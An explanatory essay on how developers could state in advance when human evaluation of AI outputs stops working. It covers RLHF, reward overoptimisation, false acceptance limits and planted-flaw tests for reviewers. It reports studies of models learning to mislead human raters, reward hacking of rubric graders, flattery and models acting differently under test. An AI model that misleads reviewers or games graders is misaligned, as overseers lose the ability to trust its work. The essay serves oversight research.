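# Stating in advance when human evaluation of AI outputs will stop working

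## Where AI development depends on human judgement

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on human evaluation, which means people judging whether an AI output is correct or good. People rate answers during training, supply the standard that tests measure against, and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Human evaluation works reasonably well while outputs are short and the subject is familiar, but many researchers expect it to stop working once the work is too hard, too long or too strange for a reviewer to check. A developer that shares this expectation could state in advance, in its safety plan, which kinds of task reviewers will fail to judge, at what level of AI capability this will happen, and how the company will respond. Researchers have so far only partly answered whether developers should do this and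 how anyone could make such a statement precise enough to test.

### Training on human ratings

The best-known use of human evaluation is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps, which usually follow a long round of training on text from the web.

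Developers first sample outputs $x_i$ from the model and show them to people, often two at a time, and ask which is better. The answer is $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the rater and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise, included because the same person may answer differently on another day.

People cannot rate every output that training consumes, so developers next train a second model, the reward model $\hat{r}_\phi$, to predict the ratings. They choose its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

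$$\sum_{i} \ell(\hat{r}_\phi(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r(\phi),$$

where $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from the real rating and $\lambda_r$ is a term that keeps the reward model from fitting the noise. In the last step they adjust the original model so that its outputs $x$ earn, on average, the highest possible value of

$$\hat{r}_\phi(x) + \lambda_p.$$

Here $\hat{r}_\phi(x)$ is the reward model's score, and $\lambda_p$ is a term that typically penalises the model for drifting far from where it started.

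Training pushes the model towards outputs that score well, and the score is a prediction of what raters would approve rather than a person's own judgement. The method works when raters approve of good outputs, and developers do not have to write a rule for a good answer or produce good answers themselves. But this optimisation pressure also favours outputs that only look good, if raters would approve of them. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters could not tell the difference because they saw only flat images of the scene.

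Training methods other than RLHF also depend on human judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) lists some of them, including filtering harmful material out of training text, and concludes that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement".

### Testing a model and deciding that it is safe

Capability tests often stand in for a person's decision, even though many run automatically and so look more objective. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined a well-known benchmark in which AI agents fix real faults in open-source software and automatic tests mark the fixes. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 fixes written by AI. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had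 passed the tests. That figure already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency: METR mixed in human-written fixes that the projects had really accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about current systems. The 68% is the more lasting finding because it concerns the human standard itself.

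Some skills have no automatic test. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted to measure how well models judge research proposals, and its researchers wrote that they have to treat human judgement as the truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. Because people often disagree about proposals, the researchers looked for cases where people agree. This is sensible, but it means the test doesn't measure how well models judge the proposals that divide reviewers.

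Human judgement matters most in deciding whether a model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this as an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a model is to be safe, based on many pieces of evidence. Researchers can't test a powerful model by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how far each result applies to the powerful model and combine the results. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Ten independent findings would be reassuring, but if all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they fail together, and the assessment goes wrong even though no single experiment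 contains a mistake.

### Why researchers expect reviewers to fall behind

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team with a four-year deadline and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the reason: "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". The company concluded that RLHF would not scale to such systems because it depends on human supervision. OpenAI's *The research problem* gives the example of a future system that proposes a million lines of complicated code in a programming language it invented.

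Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had already graphed the argument in a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). He compared the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, which rises with progress, with the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which does not. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the first exceeds the second. An advance statement would have to name the tasks and specify the measured level of capability at that point.

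Casper and colleagues divided the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, such as tired or careless raters, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which require a different method. They classed two problems with raters' judgement as fundamental: people judge difficult work poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and people can be misled, so a model can be rewarded for sounding confident when it is wrong. As evidence of the first, they cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Bowkis and colleagues add that the two problems compound each other. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are increasingly the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

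None of this establishes when human evaluation will stop working, and the early evidence was mixed. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that hired raters could still usually tell whether a chatbot's response was good. Leike also reported an experiment at OpenAI in which a small model stood in for the human rater and labelled training data for a larger one. When the task was predicting which answers people prefer, the larger model ended up hardly better than the small one. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but conceded that the argument relies on an analogy, because people are not small models.

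By October 2026, Shi and colleagues had compared people and models directly, using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions relevant to safety, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and the AI model 65.3%. These figures need careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately picked sets of questions that a screening model got wrong at least 30% of the time, and the raters came from an online pool of people who do AI tasks. On 12.7% of the questions the committee was right and the model wrong, so people could still contribute. AI assistance reduced that contribution. On questions the model had got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time unaided, and 20.6% when they chose from a short list of answers that the model had prepared.

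### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Reviewers will fail on some tasks before others. Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 essay by Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as their example of proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on what is correct. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies for its field.

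A fuzzy task, one whose criteria for success nobody can write down exactly, can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for example. The fuzzy tasks that threaten human evaluation are those on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, because reviewers share the mistake and adding more reviewers does not remove it. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that fuzzy tasks rarely make it into benchmarks because they are hard to grade. A developer could therefore see its benchmark scores rise and learn little about the work its reviewers are least able to check.

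### Automatically checked rewards and AI graders

One might answer that RLHF is yesterday's method. Much current training uses rewards that no person hands out. For mathematics and code, a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. For open questions, another AI model does the marking, usually with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The grader decides for each criterion $j$ whether the answer meets it ($V_j = 1$) or not ($V_j = 0$), and in one common scheme the reward is

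$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j},$$

with negative weights $w_j$ for things an answer ought to avoid. *Judging the Judges* (2026) explains the appeal: medicine and science have many questions for which no calculator or compiler can settle the answer, and a rubric turns a vague preference into a number.

AI development is relying less on people to judge each answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes this change in five levels. At the first, a person judges each answer. The second uses reusable graders that encode human criteria, the third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth the system generates its own tasks. The fifth is an idealised loop in which model, rewards and tasks all develop together. People remain responsible for the objectives, starting data, tools, safety constraints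 and independent audits, and many automatic checks use reference answers or tests that people wrote. The choices people make in writing these tests affect which answers pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found that tests taken from real software projects can reject valid fixes because a programmer wrote them to confirm one particular fix.

AI graders also make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of graders. One cheap grader, which they singled out after seeing the results, came within one point in a hundred of the best on average, at roughly 1% of the estimated cost of marking with leading models. This is good evidence that training doesn't go wrong as soon as the grader errs.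 But the final scores also came from AI judges, which Plesner and colleagues acknowledge may share the graders' biases. For the human check, two experts in rubric data reviewed 50 of one judge's verdicts and found no errors, but this check could not reveal errors that the experts were unable to see.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the criteria for which a grader began to give credit as models trained. With a weak grader on medical questions, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But better grading did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that compared answers without it preferred the model from before training, which was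 more accurate and more concise. To support their use of the three judges, Mahmoud and colleagues report that the judges agree with human graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another.

So the objection largely succeeds for crisp tasks, where a sound automatic check can keep working after human reviewers no longer can. On fuzzy tasks, people have moved from judging individual answers to writing rubrics, choosing graders and occasionally auditing outputs. Their judgement can still fail, and the failures are harder to notice because fewer people look at fewer outputs. Some developers hope that the skills models learn on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt it. They think models write well because people can judge writing and so provide a usable training signal. If people cannot judge the work on a task, they also cannot measure whether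 the skill has carried over to it.

### The proposal

A developer's safety plan would name in advance a failure point for each kind of task on which the developer relies on reviewers. This is the capability level at which human evaluation no longer meets a stated standard of reliability. The plan would give the evidence for each failure point and commit the company to an action on reaching it. A hypothetical plan might say, "Once our models write software changes that would take an engineer a week, we expect reviewers with half a day each to approve more than one in ten of the seriously flawed ones. Our trials on shorter changes suggest this. From then on, we will not count a reviewer's approval as evidence that a model is safe." No published source appears to call for all of this. Different researchers have argued for the parts separately, and some parts have much better support than others.

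A model that behaves differently when it detects a test poses another problem. Reviewers may judge every output correctly and still be wrong about the model, because the outputs they saw were not typical of it. Better reviewers would not fix this. An advance statement concerns a different case, in which the output is genuine and complete but the reviewer still cannot tell whether it is right. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) deals with dangers closer to the problem of misleading samples, and reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

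## Deciding what counts as failure

A developer who writes that human evaluation will "stop working" could mean at least four things. Reviewers might do no better than guessing. Their false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs they approve, might exceed a limit set in advance. Further training might increase approval while the outputs become less correct. Or a proper check might take more time or expertise than the reviewers have. These could happen at different levels of capability, so the developer's choice of definition determines when a safety plan takes effect.

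### Guessing, false acceptance and the cost of checking

Human evaluation can become useless for a safety decision well before reviewers' accuracy falls to chance. Chance is still an attractive standard for failure because nobody has to pick a number. If a task offers two answers and reviewers choose the right one half the time, their judgement adds nothing.

Suppose a model writes 100 software changes, of which 70 are correct. Reviewers approve 90% of the correct changes, which is 63, and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 9. Of the 72 changes they approve, 87.5% are correct. In general,

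$$\text{share of approved outputs that are correct} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are correct, $a$ is the share of correct outputs that reviewers approve, and $f$ is the false acceptance rate.

If false acceptance rises to 60%, the share of approved changes that are correct falls to 78%. If the work also gets harder, so that only 30 of the 100 changes are correct, the share falls to 39%, and reviewers approve more wrong changes than correct ones. They still classify 55 of the 100 changes correctly, which is better than flipping a coin. But rejecting every change without looking would classify 70 correctly, so even "chance" is less clear than it seems. The decline would also be hard to detect from the approval rate, because reviewers approve 72 changes at the start and 69 at the end.

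A limit on false acceptance caps the share of flawed outputs that reviewers approve. Approving a flawed output is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, because it can put the flawed output into use, while a wrong rejection wastes work. A developer can measure the false acceptance rate without knowing how often the model is right, by planting known flaws in outputs and counting how many of the flaws reviewers miss. But reviewers could meet the limit by rejecting everything, so a plan also has to state how many correct outputs they approve.

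A developer can often apply a criterion based on time and expertise without knowing the right answers, by recording how long a thorough check takes and comparing that with the hours its reviewers have. But whether a check fits within the available time doesn't establish whether its result is correct, as the 2022 experiment with model-written summaries showed. Time and expertise work better as conditions attached to a false acceptance limit, because the false acceptance rate means little unless the developer says who did the checking and for how long.

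### Errors that more reviewers cannot remove

A developer whose reviewers make too many mistakes might hire more reviewers and take a majority vote. Whether this helps depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose each of five reviewers errs 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same output, which happens with probability

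$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{5-k} \approx 0.16.$$

If the error is systematic, so that all five make it together, the majority is wrong 30% of the time. Real panels usually fall between the two cases.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows how to measure how independent a panel's votes are, using nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers. The researchers estimated how often each judge mistakes one answer for another, separately for easy, middling and hard items. They then simulated 10,000 votes on each item as if the judges erred independently, and compared the simulated majority's accuracy with the real one. The simulation already accounts for item difficulty, so the remaining gap reflects dependence that difficulty does not explain. The nine judges were worth about two independent votes. The calculation also applies to human judges, so a developer could run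 it on its human reviewers wherever it has trustworthy answers.

Human evaluators can also make the same mistakes as each other. Casper and colleagues note that raters asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors even in schemes designed to help people check models more capable than themselves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, so polling more of them would not have exposed the mistake. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human colleague would make them. For example, a research agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being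 tested.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the AI Security Institute, turns this worry into an explicit assumption about debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which questions those are. The choice of $\mu$ matters because people might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally receive, while the debaters' training steers the argument towards exactly that 1%.

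RLHF can steer a model towards its raters' mistakes in the same way. A false acceptance rate measured on a general sample of work may greatly understate how often the same reviewers accept bad outputs from a model trained on their ratings. The developer has to measure the rate on the trained model's outputs and repeat the measurement as training continues.

### How far training can go before quality falls

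The failure criterion with the most developed mathematics is that approval rises while correctness falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as a model is optimised more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised outputs for a proxy's score and measured how the gold model scored them.

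They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model, and they worked with its square root, $d$. The gold score followed

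$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. $R$ is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that eventually overtakes it. Both come from fitting the curve to data, and they differ with the method and with the size and training data of the proxy.

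Quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-$n$, differentiating gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so the peak lies at

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

At twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$, the outputs are back to the quality they started with. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

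$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*},$$

and the gain is gone at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. The proxy's score generally kept rising after the gold score had turned down, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data only up to a thousand samples, then tested it by running the experiment up to 60,000. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this extended the range from about 6 units to about 10. They report that their formulas predicted accurately, but warn against relying on such extrapolation for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do.

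The experiment is weaker evidence about human evaluation than its curves make it appear, because it measured only the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. It left out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, which occurs, for instance, when a rater chooses an answer that only appears to meet the request. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. The peak at $d^{*}$ marks the point where the proxy stops being a good substitute for its labeller, but a human labeller might have been wrong from the start.

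A common remedy is to pause, collect fresh ratings and train a new reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final score. Fresh ratings correct the reward model's errors, but not errors that the raters repeat each time.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality, that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the data do not clearly favor either formula. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the problem as persisting across RLHF, direct methods and choosing among finished answers.

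Quality doesn't always rise and then fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. Gao and colleagues had already shown that some kinds of independent random noise in the reward only slow the gain. They attributed the decline mainly to patterns that break down outside the training data. For instance, longer answers may be better among the training examples but stop being better once they are longer than any of those examples. A developer therefore can't assume that quality will peak, and rising quality doesn't prove that the reviewers are reliable.

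Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their simplified model, the achievable gain $\Delta$ obeys roughly

$$\Delta \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Here $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation has no more information about preferences to draw on, and it risks doing damage. More data helps slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by only about 40%.

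Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the amount of data, $M$, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained 57.1%. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. The labels again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

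### When training makes reviewers worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the gap that Gao and colleagues had left out. They chose two tasks with known answers: answering two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), and writing short programs. They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters each and asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

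For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of this task and one on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For programming, reviewers in a pilot study wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This crude rule agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as the reviewers agreed with one another.

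| Setup | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. Reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. Trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

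Whether reviewers failed also depends heavily on the criterion. If failure means doing no better than chance, reviewers failed only on questions with the task-specific reward, where they were wrong 58.5% of the time. Guessing would have produced fewer errors on average, so the model's arguments were misleading them. Adding reviewers would then increase the error rate. If each of five people had a 58.5% chance of error on every question and they erred independently, the majority would be wrong about 66% of the time. With a false acceptance limit of one in ten, reviewers had already failed in all three setups before RLHF began. A criterion that requires correctness to fall might never have been met, because correctness stayed roughly flat while approval rose. Three minutes was too little time for the reviewers, but the questions were within human ability, since groups of three to five people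 without a time limit had supplied the reference answers.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* they report that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 89% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the story. When a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

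Chandna and colleagues reran the setup with the general reward, using the full story, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose above 70%, instead of staying near the 50% expected from guessing. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy dropped back towards chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the model or prompt mattered too. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups.

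Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because a rater with little time can't check a long text either. This partly justifies hiding the story from the grader. It is a weaker justification for hiding it from the model being trained, which then had no way to learn to answer correctly. The experiment is best read as showing that approval can diverge from correctness when neither the model nor its grader can see the evidence. It is poor evidence of how often or how far the two diverge in ordinary RLHF, and the models it used are now several generations old.

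A later experiment found the same separation without those faults. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two shopping assistants to advise customers who could not see all of a product's features. The first learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the second from ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave the ratings during training, but 200 people took part in the evaluation. When they made their decision, they rated the assistants almost identically, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

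Immediate approval ratings did not separate good advice from bad, and delaying the rating largely solved the problem. Delay suits tasks whose results appear soon and do no harm, or that a developer can simulate well. It helps less with judging whether a powerful model is safe, because that judgement is meant to prevent bad outcomes before they happen.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a shopping test. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they caution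 that ratings from paid annotators may have different effects.

### Setting a limit on a gradual decline

One could object that none of this identifies a failure point, because reviewers get worse gradually as work gets harder, so any cutoff is arbitrary. The objection applies even to the formulas of Gao and colleagues, which have a definite peak, because the gain falls slowly just past it. In best-of-$n$ selection, going 10% beyond the best distance loses only 1% of the gain, and going 50% beyond it loses 25%.

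The objection is right about the curve, but a limit doesn't need a cliff. Impairment from alcohol also rises gradually, and countries still set a legal limit for drivers. What the objection does establish is that the limit is a choice, so the developer owes a reason for it. The reason can come from the use the developer makes of approval. Suppose it needs a share $t$ of approved outputs to be correct. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the highest false acceptance rate it can tolerate:

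$$f \le \frac{p\,a\,(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}.$$

The invented reviewers approve 90% of correct outputs. If 90% of the outputs they approve must be correct, their false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect outputs they approve) can be as high as 23% when the model is right 70% of the time, but only about 4% when it is right 30% of the time. A single fixed limit on false acceptance would therefore become too lax as a developer gave its model harder work, even if the reviewers stayed as good as before.

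Choosing $t$ is harder, and so is finding out whether reviewers meet the limit when nobody has the right answers. A commenter on the AI Security Institute's post asked how an experiment could verify the error rate $\varepsilon$ on questions that have no trusted answers. One reply proposed giving some of the questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, to get a better estimate. Another suggested raising the amount of human error that the method guards against until the protection starts to block useful work, then lowering it slightly, and acknowledged that this sets the level by what is competitive rather than by what is safe. A developer may end up setting its false acceptance limit the same way, but its plan should then say so, because a reader would otherwise take the number for a judgement about safety.

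A gradual curve also means that a small change in the limit can move the failure point a long way. If false acceptance rises by one percentage point each time task length doubles, moving the limit from 10% to 12% would let the developer keep relying on reviewers for tasks four times as long. A developer that had already built a model capable of those longer tasks would have a motive to argue for 12%. Fixing the limit before the results arrive removes much of that temptation, and publishing the whole curve lets outsiders see where a stricter limit would have put the failure point.

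## Testing reviewers with errors planted in advance

To find out whether its reviewers meet a false acceptance limit, a developer needs outputs whose faults it already knows. The most direct way to get them is to take outputs it knows to be good and plant flaws in some of them. The developer then gives the whole set to its reviewers without saying which ones have flaws. From their decisions, the developer can calculate a false acceptance rate and a false alarm rate, the share of untouched outputs that reviewers reject.

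Medical journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before AI developers did. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and counted the errors they detected. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers' miss rate starts anywhere near a limit of one in ten.

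### Designing the test

The test should use the reviewers whose approval the safety plan relies on, with the time and tools they normally have. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, came close to this at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model that points out faults in code, and compared it with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's training data. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each item, and could run the code.

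CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to bugs that were hard to spot. They thought some people could surely have beaten the models of 2024, but those people were not producing the training data, so their ability would have been the wrong thing to measure.

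The same contractors planted the bugs by editing ChatGPT's answers to introduce a subtle fault, then wrote an explanation of it as if they had caught it in review. A third person can use the explanation to judge whether a reviewer found the planted bug or complained about something else. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, and small classifiers did poorly. A developer needs a check like this because its reviewers may otherwise learn to recognise the tampering instead of the error.

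Flaws should also vary in subtlety, so that the developer can see when reviewers start to miss subtle ones but still catch obvious ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, made by planting four types of error, at three levels of severity, in 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. It tests AI reviewers, but a developer could give the same material to people. A subtle numerical error, for example, changes the second decimal place between a paper's abstract and its body, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers spread up to 12 errors across three copies of each paper, because a copy with too many errors would not resemble a real paper, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. For most reviewers and types of error, detection rose with severity. The levels are comparable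 only within a type, so a "subtle" citation error may be much harder to find than a "subtle" numerical one.

Test designers can easily forget to plant omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. The equivalent in a software change would be a missing security check, and a test made up only of wrong lines of code would not measure how often reviewers overlook such omissions.

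Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the figure of 71 is hard to interpret. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

Reviewers will probably look harder if they know they are being tested, or if half the outputs contain a flaw. The developer can avoid both problems by slipping planted flaws into the ordinary queue, as long as somebody removes them afterwards. This also adds little work. Suppose one item in ten contains a planted flaw and each review takes 50 minutes. Testing 59 flaws then means reviewing 590 items, which takes nearly 500 hours, but only about 49 of those hours go on the altered items, and the reviewers had to do the rest anyway. To measure the false alarm rate, the developer also has to add some outputs it has already verified, because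 nobody knows which ordinary outputs are correct.

### How many planted flaws are enough

If reviewers miss 5% of flaws, the probability that they catch all $n$ flaws in a test is $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n = 59$, so a test with 59 planted flaws and no misses supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. A test needs 299 planted flaws and no misses to support a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence.

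When reviewers miss some of the planted flaws, the result is less conclusive than it looks. If they miss 8 flaws out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true miss rate runs from roughly 3.5% to 15%. A developer that had set a limit of 10% still wouldn't know whether the reviewers had passed.

If a developer plants 100 flaws, reviewers can miss at most 4 for the test to show with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 10%. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 8% would do that well only about 9% of the time, so the test would usually fail to show that they meet the limit. Giving them an 80% chance of passing would take roughly 1,300 planted flaws, compared with about 200 for reviewers who miss 5%. The test therefore requires the most planted flaws when reviewers are close to the limit, which is also when a clear result matters most for an advance statement.

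These numbers apply to each kind of task separately. Zubeldia and colleagues planted about 45 errors of each type in their astrophysics papers. Their 95% intervals for a reviewer's overall detection rate extended 5 to 9 percentage points either way, but those for a single error type often extended more than 10.

The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent. Suppose five reviewers each check the same 20 flaws, for 100 judgements in all. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two reviewers' results on the same flaw, and $m$ is the number of reviewers per flaw, the judgements are worth about

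$$\frac{100}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$ that is 33, and if the reviewers' errors are completely systematic ($\rho = 1$) it is 20. The developer learns more from giving each reviewer different flaws, with enough overlap to estimate $\rho$.

A developer should repeat the test with fresh flaws for each new model, and whenever the reviewers' time limits or tools change. But each repeat gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. Reviewers who miss exactly 10% of flaws have about a 2% chance of passing one 100-flaw test, and about a 21% chance of passing at least one of ten. So the plan should commit the developer to reporting every round.

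### Using experts as the answer key

A developer can also test reviewers on errors that a model made by itself, if experts are available to identify them. Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this in 2021 called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable model, except that experts can check their conclusions.

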